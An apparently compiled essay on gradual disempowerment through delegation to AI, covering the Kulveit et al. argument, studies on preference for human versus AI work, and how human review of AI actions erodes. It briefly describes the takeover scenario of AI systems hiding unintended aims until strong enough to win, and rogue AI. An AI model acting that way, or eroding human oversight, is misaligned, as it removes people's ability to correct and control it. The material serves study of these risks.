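# Gradual disempowerment through delegation to AI, and whether people will keep institutions human-run

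## The two arguments and where they come from

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of people's ability to steer the economy, culture and the state, without artificial intelligence (AI) seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues gave the idea its standard form in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper that the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted later that year. In their account, the loss happens through delegation, which here means letting an AI system make or effectively settle a decision that a person used to make. Researchers disagree about whether delegation will go far enough to cause this loss, and much of their disagreement is about what people want from the institutions that serve them.

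### The claim and the reply

The everyday version of the claim is that people hand decisions to machines through taste and habit. Machines produce answers, plans, entertainment and companionship that people prefer to what "real life" offers, which is often slower, more expensive and worse. Each time people choose the machine's version, they leave a little more of the choice to it. Eventually the machines make the decisions without anyone having voted for that.

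Hochman (2026), in *AI may not take over the world*, an opinion piece for the Israeli news site Ynet, illustrates gradual disempowerment with an imaginary AI system called Solomon, which has no consciousness and no wish to rule anyone. Tel Aviv's city hall asks Solomon how to cut traffic congestion by 20%, and the advice works. The Health Ministry asks how to reduce smoking, and smoking falls. Solomon then proposes automatic speed restrictions in cars to halve road deaths, and a ban on driving to eliminate them. To stop terrorism, it asks for people's messages, locations, purchases and searches. Officials ask whether it could manage without this data, and it says it could, but the solution would be 40% less effective. At each of the harder choices, somebody clicks "Accept".

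Solomon's advice in this story is never wrong. Every answer achieves what the officials asked for, and the harm comes from the narrow questions and the combined effect of the answers. But nothing in the story stops next year's mayor from clicking "Reject". For the loss to last, something has to make going back difficult, such as dependence on the system, competition from those who keep using it, or citizens' loss of any means to force a reversal. The academic version of the argument is an attempt to explain this difficulty.

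The reply to the claim is that people care about more than results. They like to know that a person taught the class, heard the case or cooked the meal, and they will often pay more or accept something worse for that. The extra they pay, or the quality they give up, is the human premium. The economist Alex Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human providing them. For institutions, the reply is that essential tasks such as waste collection, power generation and government will stay with people, because people value human-run institutions and will insist on them.

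For this to work, people must prefer human-run services in sewage and electricity as well as in nursing and live music, even when those services are much more expensive. They also need a way to act on that preference. A customer can pick a barber, but hardly anyone picks who balances the grid. Finally, people must care about who makes the decisions, and not only about who does the work, because "human-run" here describes an institution in which people make the decisions that matter, whoever or whatever carries them out. A power station whose two hundred employees carry out an AI system's instructions is not human-run, while an automated station with nobody on site may well be, if people decide how much it generates, at what price and at what risk.

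### One council, three questions

Suppose a town council starts using an AI system to write its annual budget. The councillors still meet, talk for an evening and sign the budget.

One question is who does the work. The AI system now drafts the budget, while people still fill potholes and empty bins. Economists track something close to this for a whole country with the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work.

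Whether the councillors decide depends on more than their signature. They have formal authority, which is the recognised right to decide. Real authority is effective control over what is decided. If the councillors understand the draft, strike out lines and send it back, they have real authority too, and the council is human-run even though a machine wrote every figure. If they sign whatever arrives because nobody left at the council could check it or write another draft before the deadline, real authority has moved to the AI system, while the councillors keep formal authority.

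Whether the council still needs people is a separate question. At present it needs residents to pay taxes, largely out of their wages, to work as clerks and drivers, and to generally go along with its rules. That gives residents leverage, the power to change what an institution does by withholding something it needs. If the town drew most of its revenue from a data centre and used machines to clean the streets, residents could still vote, but they would have little else to withhold.

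These answers can vary independently. Whether a town keeps its whole workforce or automates it, the town may keep or lose control of its decisions. It may also have attentive, independent councillors this year while its need for the residents disappears, and nothing would look wrong yet. Much of the argument over gradual disempowerment goes wrong by overlooking this. Evidence that people will keep certain jobs is weak evidence about who will decide, and even weaker evidence about whether anyone will have to listen to them.

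### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned above all with the need for people. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures are large systems that shape everyone's future, and at present they broadly deliver what people want. Nothing in their nature guarantees this.

2. Two things keep them serving people. Explicit control is deliberate steering, for example by voting, buying, striking or regulating. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. It is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever lived without it.

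3. When AI systems replace human labour and thought, both weaken. A government that does not depend on its citizens' work has less reason to keep them educated, healthy and content. Citizens without wages have less to spend and no strike to threaten. What the systems produce can then drift away from what people want.

4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, such as selling a harmful product at a profit. AI systems may chase such rewards more effectively than human staff do, which widens the drift.

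5. The systems affect one another. Money buys political influence, and political influence makes more money. As EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) notes, the paper's analogy is the tobacco industry, whose economic power reached into politics and culture.

6. If all of them drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme case they cannot even feed and protect themselves, which the six authors count as an existential catastrophe.

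Competition drives the process. A company that delegates well to AI gains on its rivals, so a manager who would prefer to keep people in charge may not be free to do so.

The argument depends most on its third step. Someone who grants everything else can still deny that institutions serve people mainly because they need them, and point to constitutions, habits and decency as other reasons. The sixth step covers two possible outcomes that require different amounts of evidence. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have less and less control over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs. Evidence that makes relative disempowerment likely may not make absolute disempowerment much more likely, since a rich automated economy could support its idle population at little cost. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales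 makes a related point about AI takeover, using philosophical work on power to distinguish several senses in which humanity might lose it, each of which depends on its own empirical claims. Both outcomes also differ from power concentration, in which humans remain in control but a few people gain power while most lose it.

EconoTimes fairly describes the paper as a scenario that offers no proof that any society has lost control and gives no probability or timetable. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic. He later told Robert Wiblin, in August 2025, that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. This is one researcher's judgement about doom in general, and it can't be derived from the six steps.

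### How this differs from a takeover

In the better-known scenario, AI systems acquire aims that their makers did not intend, hide them, and act once they are strong enough to win. That scenario requires deception, a large gap in capability and a decisive moment. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any of these, even if capabilities improve in small steps, AI systems don't coordinate, and people have good reasons each time they hand over a decision.

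Gradual disempowerment can happen even with aligned AI. Writers define "aligned" in different ways; here it means that an AI system does what the person or organisation operating it wants. Duvenaud's main point to Wiblin was that solving alignment in this sense would not be enough, because the pressures on a civilisation of obedient machines could still leave people without control of the future. A company's AI system may do exactly what the company wants while the company needs its workers and customers less and less. Broader definitions that require an aligned system to serve humanity as a whole would rule out some of this by definition, but they leave open who would build such a system and why a firm would buy it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an early response to the paper, accepts that the problem remains even in worlds that escape faster disasters, and calls all the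 known remedies "horrible, perhaps unthinkably so".

Developers' safety tests examine a model for dishonesty or dangerous skills. A model could pass every such test and still take part in gradual disempowerment, because the harm arises from the relationship between institutions and the people they used to need.

### Older versions

The fear is over a century old. In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in single cells, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, music, medicine and conversation by screen. They have come to dislike sunlight, travel and touch. A popular lecturer warns his audience to beware of first-hand ideas, and recommends ideas that have passed through many other minds. This is almost exactly the everyday claim that people come to prefer the processed product to direct experience. Forster also described the loss of competence that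 follows. No one in the story understands the Machine as a whole, so when it begins to fail people complain, grow used to the faults, and die when it stops. But his Machine is hardly a decision-maker in the modern sense, and people die because it breaks down, whereas the 2025 argument is about machines that keep working.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came closer to the present form of the argument in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for *Wired* in 2000. Joy quoted a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to the passage, people would let machines make more and more decisions because machine decisions brought better results, until the decisions that kept society running were too complex for people to make. By then, switching the machines off would amount to suicide, although people would neither have handed over power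 on purpose nor lost it to a revolt. If people did keep control, a tiny elite would hold it. The author of the passage was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy found the bombings appalling but thought the reasoning deserved an answer. Joy himself worried mostly about technologies that can copy themselves, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

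Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, brought the idea into modern AI safety with "What failure looks like" (2019). Half of the essay describes AI systems that seek influence and eventually break free of human control. The other half describes a failure that doesn't require such systems. Christiano argued that machine learning is good at pursuing what people can measure, which is often a stand-in for what they want, such as reported crimes for actual crimes or wealth on paper for real control over resources. As society relies more on these systems, the measurements improve while what people care about gets worse, and people gradually lose the ability to notice or correct the problem. In this account, the harm comes from systems with slightly wrong goals. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people can lose out even when each system's goals are exactly what its operator intended,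 because people have lost their leverage.

### Ten framings of one phrase

About a year after the paper came out, its co-author David Krueger admitted that the concept still confused people and was not entirely clear to him. In *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, he listed the versions he had used or come across, which differ more than their shared name suggests.

In the version Krueger identifies as basically the paper's own, companies and governments do not intrinsically care about anybody. They rely on people because people are currently the best means to profit, growth or national security, and they will switch to AI when it becomes the better one. Two other framings propose a deeper cause. Some readers blame capitalism. Krueger finds this a serviceable starting point for people who already think that way, but he objects that governments, including communist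 ones, have also turned on their own citizens. Others speak of a "meta-crisis", a term he associates with Daniel Schmachtenberger, for whatever underlies all of today's crises. Krueger takes this to mean that societies are bad at making decisions and working out what is true together.

Other framings concern competition. In the evolutionary framing, those who give AI systems more power and resources outcompete those who hold back, until AI systems have everything. In the "Moloch" framing, named after the essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the means displace the ends. People hand over power to get something they want, then have to keep handing over more just to stay competitive. Krueger adds that outsourcing has no natural limit, even where trust is missing. An organisation may use an AI system it considers unsafe because the system is too useful to give up, as a police chief may keep a reckless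 officer who solves cases.

In this last framing, people delegate to machines even though they dislike and distrust them, whereas the popular claim is that people delegate because they like what machines give them. Proof that people prefer human involvement would therefore count heavily against the popular claim but much less against this one, unless the preference is strong enough to change who wins the competition.

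The other four framings go in different directions again:

- AI companies openly aim to automate all human labour, and the people who keep power may be those who merge with machines, until the human part disappears.
- Information technology rewards whatever organisations can measure and standardise, from customer-service scripts to political advertising. Krueger thinks this can happen with "stupid AI" and has arguably begun, which makes it hard to date the start of the process.
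- People who defer to AI lose skills such as critical thinking. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "WALL-E" problem, after the animated film. Krueger does not fully accept it, or see how it must lead to total disempowerment.
- Gradual disempowerment lies on a spectrum with rogue AI, and in the cases between them people lose power through recklessness or neglect. Krueger considers a combination among the likeliest outcomes, with competition driving both the handover and a careless race that eventually produces a rogue system.

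In the example of the council and its budget, the automation of all labour concerns who does the work, outsourcing and lost skills concern who decides, and the indifference of companies and governments concerns whether anyone still needs the residents. Refuting one of these points does not refute the others.

### October 2026

Krueger credits the paper with coining the term and prompting articles in the *Economist* and the *Guardian*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, mentions its own scenario with nearly the same name, "Gradual AI Disempowerment", in *Catastrophic AI Scenarios*. For a general audience, though, AI disaster mostly meant something more violent. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press article of 23 September 2026 carried by ABC News, reported that the debate had intensified after several AI executives endorsed slowing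 development. It covered nuclear war, engineered diseases and systems that evade oversight. A security researcher dismissed such arguments as science fiction. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic over safety, conceded that specific scenarios were very hard to convey.

A slow loss of influence is easier to picture, and several writers took it up within weeks. Hochman opened his column of 3 October with Coxon's resignation before turning to Solomon. On 15 October, Skorburg (2026) argued in a newsletter essay, *Will AI Harm Us?*, that AI agents are for now too unreliable to take over anything. He argued that making them reliable will mostly mean rebuilding human work around what they can do, much as the driverless-taxi company Waymo began on the tidy new streets of suburban Phoenix. He fears that rebuilding more than a rebellion. On 19 October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've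 never heard of* (2026) suggested that a slow loss of influence might be the hardest scenario to stop and quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". EconoTimes summarized the paper the next day under a headline that mentioned delegation but not doom.

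## Do people prefer what machines produce?

The everyday claim assumes that people prefer the machine's version. Kulveit and colleagues expect "more competitive machine alternatives" even in art and companionship, but an alternative can also win by being cheaper, so their argument doesn't settle whether people prefer it. Psychologists have tested this preference directly, and their results look contradictory unless we account for what the participants knew when they answered.

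In a blind test, participants judge a poem or a piece of advice without knowing who made it. In a labelled test, the experimenters name a source, sometimes falsely. If the same text scores lower when labelled "AI" than when labelled "human", the label must be responsible. A blind test therefore measures how good the output seems to people, while a labelled test also measures their attitudes to the source, which can make them think less of a poem they loved.

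### Poems, stories and pictures

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery mixed poems by famous poets with poems by ChatGPT. Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart, and rated ChatGPT's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suspected that non-experts found the AI poems simpler and easier to follow, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by a machine. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the AI poems in his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

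*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the poetry data to separate the appeal of the poems from the effect of the label. Among 230 readers who knew nothing about who wrote the poems, the AI poems averaged 5.30 on a seven-point scale and the human poems 4.18, a lead of 1.12 points. Another 466 readers were told either that named poets had written the poems or that an AI program had, and the human label raised scores by 0.81 points. If the two effects simply add up, readers who knew the truth would still prefer the AI poems, but only by about 0.3 points, nearly three-quarters less than the lead among readers who didn't know.

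Trained readers are harder to please than general readers. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors. Then 28 trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages without knowing which were AI-written. When the models worked from a prompt, the trained readers favoured the human writing about eightfold on quality, while the general readers leaned towards the AI. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works. After that, both groups preferred the AI passages, which the researchers estimate won on quality 58% of the time with trained readers and 70% with general readers. The models were GPT-4o, Claude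 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all several generations old by late 2026.

Nobody in that experiment knew the source, so it cannot show what readers would accept if they did. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave 556 people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, with no labels, true labels or false ones. People favoured whatever they believed a human had written. They counted the same feature of style for or against a passage depending on whether it was labelled as human or AI writing. AI models asked to judge the passages showed the same bias more strongly.

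The penalty isn't universal, though. In *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment with about 250 readers of short fiction, stories scored 4.72 when labelled human, 4.52 when labelled AI, and 4.37 with no label. The differences were small enough to be chance, although with groups of that size the experiment could easily have missed a modest penalty. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) reports that listeners liked music labelled as AI-made about as much as music without a label, and liked music labelled as a soundtrack more than either. Some of the apparent penalty may arise because a familiar human origin raises the ratings of the work that AI work is compared with.

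Outside the laboratory, a lot of work has no reliable label showing whether a person or a machine made it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's main data come from a test on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which 11,123 people guessed whether a human had made each of 50 pictures. The typical respondent got 60% right. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their own favourite, after allowing for their general tendency to call pictures human-made and for how the picture looked to everyone else. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% picked an AI-made favourite, and of those who picked one, 80% believed a person had made it. The respondents were volunteers from one blog's readership, so the percentages may not apply to the public. Even so, a preference for human work does little to protect human artists when buyers and viewers can't tell which work is human.

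### Advice and comfort

Studies of advice and empathy often report differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. Ordinary people wrote half of the advice and GPT-4 wrote the other half. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the AI's advice was rated higher whichever label it carried (d = 0.41), and the label had no clear effect. In the second, with 500 participants and much more prominent labels, the AI's advice was again rated higher (d = 0.53), but labelling advice as AI-written lowered its rating (d = 0.26). In the comparison closest to ordinary life, where the advice was correctly labelled, AI advice averaged 3.91 out of 5 in the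 first experiment and human advice averaged 3.64.

People may still favor AI replies when the human writers are more skilled. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared AI replies with replies from trained crisis responders. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even in a study that told them which replies came from AI. But they were rating replies meant for someone else.

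People care more about the source of comfort when they are the ones receiving it. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* describes nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who found the same reply more supportive when they believed it came from a person. Some were willing to wait for a human reply rather than get a machine's immediately. According to Harvard's account of the research, the gap almost disappeared for replies that only showed an understanding of the problem, but remained for those that expressed shared feeling or concern. This suggests that people doubt a machine can mean what it says when it expresses feeling or concern.

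*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which 691 participants repeatedly chose between a reply from a human and a reply from an AI, knowing which was which. In the first three studies, they chose the human 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate assistants had written the human replies, and by about 0.2 when the human replies came from a selected, high-quality set. The same pattern appeared when participants asked for replies about events in their own lives.

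Those participants rated only the replies they had asked for. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed this limitation by assigning partners at random. Participants first said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI system or a human stranger, then chatted by text for five minutes with the partner they were assigned. Among the 944 people whose conversations the researchers analysed, AI partners were rated clearly higher than human partners on empathy and enjoyment only by those who had wanted an AI. An automated check found the AI's messages equally empathic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the difference seems to lie in how people received them.

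Most of Shi and colleagues' participants chose the AI, 70% in one experiment and 63% in the other, whereas Wenger and colleagues found the reverse. Fear of judgement is a plausible reason. People who chose the AI expected it to judge them much less than a stranger would, and a live conversation makes that fear more vivid than a single written reply does. The share of people who prefer human empathy, whether 60% or 30%, therefore depends partly on whether the human on offer is a stranger, a friend or a therapist.

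### When people avoid algorithms and when they seek them out

Much of the older research uses two terms. "Algorithm aversion" is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it outperforms people. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues made the term well known in 2015 by showing that people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. "Algorithm appreciation", which Jennifer Logg and colleagues documented in 2019, is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion tends to be stronger among experts in their own field, which fits the trained readers' initial dislike of AI prose.

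The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Jackson Lu, Xin Qin and six colleagues. It covered 163 studies and more than 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 kinds of decision. People favoured AI only when they thought it was more capable than a person and that the task did not require treating them as individuals. Fraud detection and sorting large datasets meet both conditions, but therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis do not, because people want someone who can see what is particular about their case.

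This finding gives uneven support to the claim that people will keep institutions human-run. People resist machines most where they feel their own case is special, as in a clinic or an interview. Balancing an electricity grid and planning bin collections are impersonal tasks at which machines may well be more capable, so the same finding predicts that people will welcome machines there. Resistance in personal matters may also weaken, because a system that retains years of someone's conversations may soon stop seeming impersonal.

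*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades and found that consumers were, on average, slightly averse to AI (d = −0.21). The aversion had shrunk to almost nothing in the most recent years, particularly for judgements of competence, and it was smaller in more realistic studies. People reacted more negatively to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. This general aversion is therefore too small and unstable to keep many tasks in human hands.

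### Companions and human contact

Part of the everyday claim is that people come to prefer machines to "real life". Taken literally, this means they spend time with an AI system instead of with other people.

Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support or companionship depend heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. For companionship the figure was 4%, according to The Next Web (2026). Emotional support was a more common use among adults under 30, at one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found in May that 27% of American internet users turned to AI for "social, emotional and personal purposes", a much broader category.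 Festor and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support. Having tried AI once is very different from relying on it, and 4% is probably the best guide to how many American adults regard a chatbot as company.

It is harder to establish whether chatbots displace human company, since lonely people may seek out chatbots and would have had less company anyway. A randomised trial by Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, helps with this. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, a person or both.

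After a month of conversations lasting a few minutes a day, the share of people assigned personal topics who would choose an AI had risen from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a person had fallen from 82.6% to 72.3%. Neither share changed much among those assigned impersonal topics. Because topics were assigned at random, the personal conversations probably caused the shift. Free conversation also moved people towards AI, though the fall in choosing a person was too small to distinguish from chance. Most people would still have chosen a person at the end of the month.

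These are answers to a questionnaire, and Shi and colleagues say they do not know whether anyone later saw less of their friends. In a separate 2025 paper on the same trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues reported that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as much as a cause. So far, the controlled evidence shows a shift in whom people say they would turn to, but not a lasting fall in human contact.

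### The experience machine

Robert Nozick posed a purer version of this question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would and should refuse to plug in. He argued that people want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is hardly any kind of person. His third reason was that the machine would limit them to a world no deeper than people can construct. If he was right, people care about something besides experience, and there is a limit to how far better products can draw them away from real life.

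People can also refuse because of status quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever they already have, since everyone who hears Nozick's question believes they are already living in reality. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and that they could stay or leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, 46% chose to stay. When he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay, and when he told them they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half did.

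Most students would have left in every version if they valued contact with reality above everything else, and nearly all would have left for Monaco if they cared only about pleasant experience. Attachment to the life they knew is a good explanation for why some stayed, but it may not be the only one, because a student might stay for the sake of a mother or a friend rather than out of inertia. The groups were also small, and the students had nothing at stake.

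Dan Weijers tried to remove the influence of the status quo in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). When he gave students a version of Nozick's original question, 84% rejected the machine. He asked others to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his time in the machine and half outside, so that both lives were familiar, and a slight majority chose the machine. People may take fewer risks with their own lives than with a stranger's, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the status quo either. Together, the experiments suggest that many people do care about reality, but less than their answers to Nozick's question imply.

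Status quo bias matters for gradual disempowerment because it favours whatever people are used to. At present that means human teachers, doctors and friends, but for somebody who has confided in a machine since the age of twelve, it would mean the machine. Shi and colleagues saw a small version of this within five minutes. After the chat, 70% of those who had talked to an AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The shift occurred regardless of which partner they had originally wanted.

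Chatbot users know what they are using, use it between other activities, and carry its advice back into their real lives, which probably makes a chatbot easier to accept than Nozick's experience machine. In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, so that taking part seemed less of a break with the world, and acceptance rose from under a third of participants to about half. The argument about gradual disempowerment does not depend on people choosing to leave real life in one step, which few would ever do.

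### Three meanings of "prefer"

Much of the disagreement about what people prefer comes from using one word for three things.

People choose something in the moment when they click on it, buy it or talk to it. They state a preference when they tell a pollster or a researcher what they want. They endorse a preference on reflection if they would still hold it after considering its consequences, including what happens when everyone else chooses the same way.

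What people choose regularly differs from what they prefer on reflection. In a June 2026 Pew survey, 39% of American adults said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% said they do more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Some who said chatbots hurt presumably use them for comfort themselves. Social media provides a clearer example, since many American students used TikTok every day but would rather it did not exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that students would need an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month while their fellow students stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included.

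There is little evidence about what people would endorse after reflecting on AI. In thought experiments such as Nozick's, people reflect, but on a situation nobody has lived through, and survey respondents usually spend only a few seconds on each question. Most of the experiments rely on ratings, which belong in none of the three groups because they record how good something seemed. Wenger and colleagues' participants regularly chose against their own ratings.

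The everyday claim depends only on people choosing machines in the moment, often enough. Someone who regrets an evening spent with a chatbot has still spent it there, and the chatbot's company has still learned that it keeps people engaged. If anything, the claim is more troubling when people do not endorse their choices, because those choices are gradually leading to a result they would not have chosen deliberately. The version based on competition does not depend on people liking machines.

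Where customers can switch providers, their choices can keep people involved, though how much extra they will pay for that is a separate question. Elsewhere, people have to act on a preference for human-run institutions through votes and rules, so what they say they want, and what they want on reflection, matters more than what they click on. This supports the view that people will keep institutions human-run, because they tend to sound more attached to human involvement when asked about it than when using a convenient machine.

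### Liking the answer and handing over the decision

People could prefer machine output across the board and still not want machines to decide anything. Someone may enjoy an AI-written story without wanting an AI system to run the publishing house, and the councillors in the budget example may admire the draft but insist on choosing between the swimming pool and the library themselves. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, distinguishes acceptance of AI as a tool from acceptance of it as an agent that makes decisions. Separate evidence is needed on whether the public trusts AI to make official decisions.

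The people who choose whether to use AI are often not the people affected by the choice. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of a recruiter who sees ranking CVs as an impersonal chore that AI does better, while the applicants consider it deeply personal. Based on the meta-analysis, the recruiter should appreciate the algorithm and the applicants should resist it. But the recruiter's company buys the software, so a poll could accurately show that most people want a human to read their application without having any effect on who reads it.

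Liking what a machine produces can still lead people to delegate to it, most easily when it gives advice. Advice, unlike a poem, recommends an action, and someone who follows it without considering an alternative has let the adviser decide. Sociologist Aneesh Aneesh expects institutions to do the same. In *Heart & Soul*, a collection of expert essays from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, he predicts that hospitals, schools and courts will come to treat AI's better predictions as a reason to give it authority. The experiments on poems and break-up advice don't test this forecast.

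The experiments also differ from ordinary use. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave readers two passages to choose between, so the readers made the decision even when they picked the machine's. In ordinary use, people usually see only one answer, and they may accept it just because they like it. A council that asked for three machine-written budgets and argued over them would still be making the decision itself.

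## How delegation grows: unchecked approval and competition

People who begin by asking an AI system for advice may later stop checking what it does. This tends to happen in four steps. First, the system gives advice, which a person weighs against other views. Second, the advice becomes the default and takes effect unless somebody objects. Third, approval becomes routine, and a person still signs but hardly ever refuses. Finally, the organisation drops the review.

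In the council with the machine-written budget, delegation might grow through changes that each look reasonable compared with the previous year's practice. At first, the treasurer writes the budget and asks the system where to save money. A year later, the system writes the draft, and a councillor who wants something different has to propose an amendment and find the money for it. After three years without an amendment, the budget meeting lasts ten minutes, and somebody proposes that small items no longer need to come before the council.

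Much of the real authority shifts to an AI system when its advice becomes the default. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the company executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter who approves an AI-generated shortlist and a credit officer who approves a loan after studying a risk score. Both have formal authority, but the system has already selected the applicants and facts they see. Rejecting its recommendation takes extra work, often close to a deadline. Bader adds that if managers must defend every departure from the recommendation, their oversight becomes ceremonial. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures on how often this happens.

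### How programmers stopped approving

Software offers better evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. It used to ask permission before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a mode in which Claude makes these decisions itself. The preview began on 24 March, all users could choose the mode by 10 July, and on 14 August it became the default for individual and team subscriptions.

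Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the new default partly by how people used the old system. Users approved 97% of permission requests. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Many programmers had stopped reviewing actions before the company changed the default. A separate AI classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

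Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each coding session, replaced one ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic was testing its own product, so programmers at work may be more careful. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers grew less careful as the session went on.

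Users paid more attention to larger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, in which experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, engineers review the finished code. People can stop approving individual actions and still decide what the software should do, as long as somebody actually reads the plan or the result.

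### When a check is worth its cost

Whether a review survives depends partly on arithmetic. Checking a decision pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of checking.

Suppose each mistake by an AI system costs a company $1,000, a reviewer catches 60% of mistakes, and each check costs $20 in reviewer time. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, a check saves $30 on average (0.05 × 0.6 × $1,000), which is more than it costs. If a better system is wrong in only 2% of cases, the same check saves $12, so the company loses $8 per check on average. Checks break even at an error rate of about 3.3%. Below that rate, a manager has a financial reason to cancel the review, even without much trust in the system.

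Customers may not notice that nobody reviews the decisions any more, because the error rate stays the same. Under the old arrangement, the reviewer missed 40% of the errors, so 2% of all decisions went out wrong. With the better system and no reviewer, 2% still do.

People continue to review decisions where mistakes are expensive. At an error rate of 2%, a check is still worthwhile if a mistake costs more than about $1,670, so a bank might keep human review for mortgages and drop it for overdraft fees. The company can also check only the cases the system flags as least certain. If one in ten of those is wrong, checking a flagged case saves $60 on average. A tool that cut the cost of a check to $10 would make review worth doing again even at a 2% error rate.

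A company that reasons this way counts only its own losses. If a bank loses $100 in interest by wrongly refusing a loan, but the applicant loses a house, the bank will check its decisions too little. The formula also counts only errors as bad decisions. If councillors would rather have a library than a swimming pool, a draft that funds the pool contains no error, so the formula counts no benefit from their review.

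The catch rate of 60% is also optimistic if real reviewers are anything like Anthropic's testers:

| AI error rate | Chance that the reviewer catches an error | Average saving per check | Does a $20 check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | $30.00 | Yes |
| 2% | 60% | $12.00 | No |
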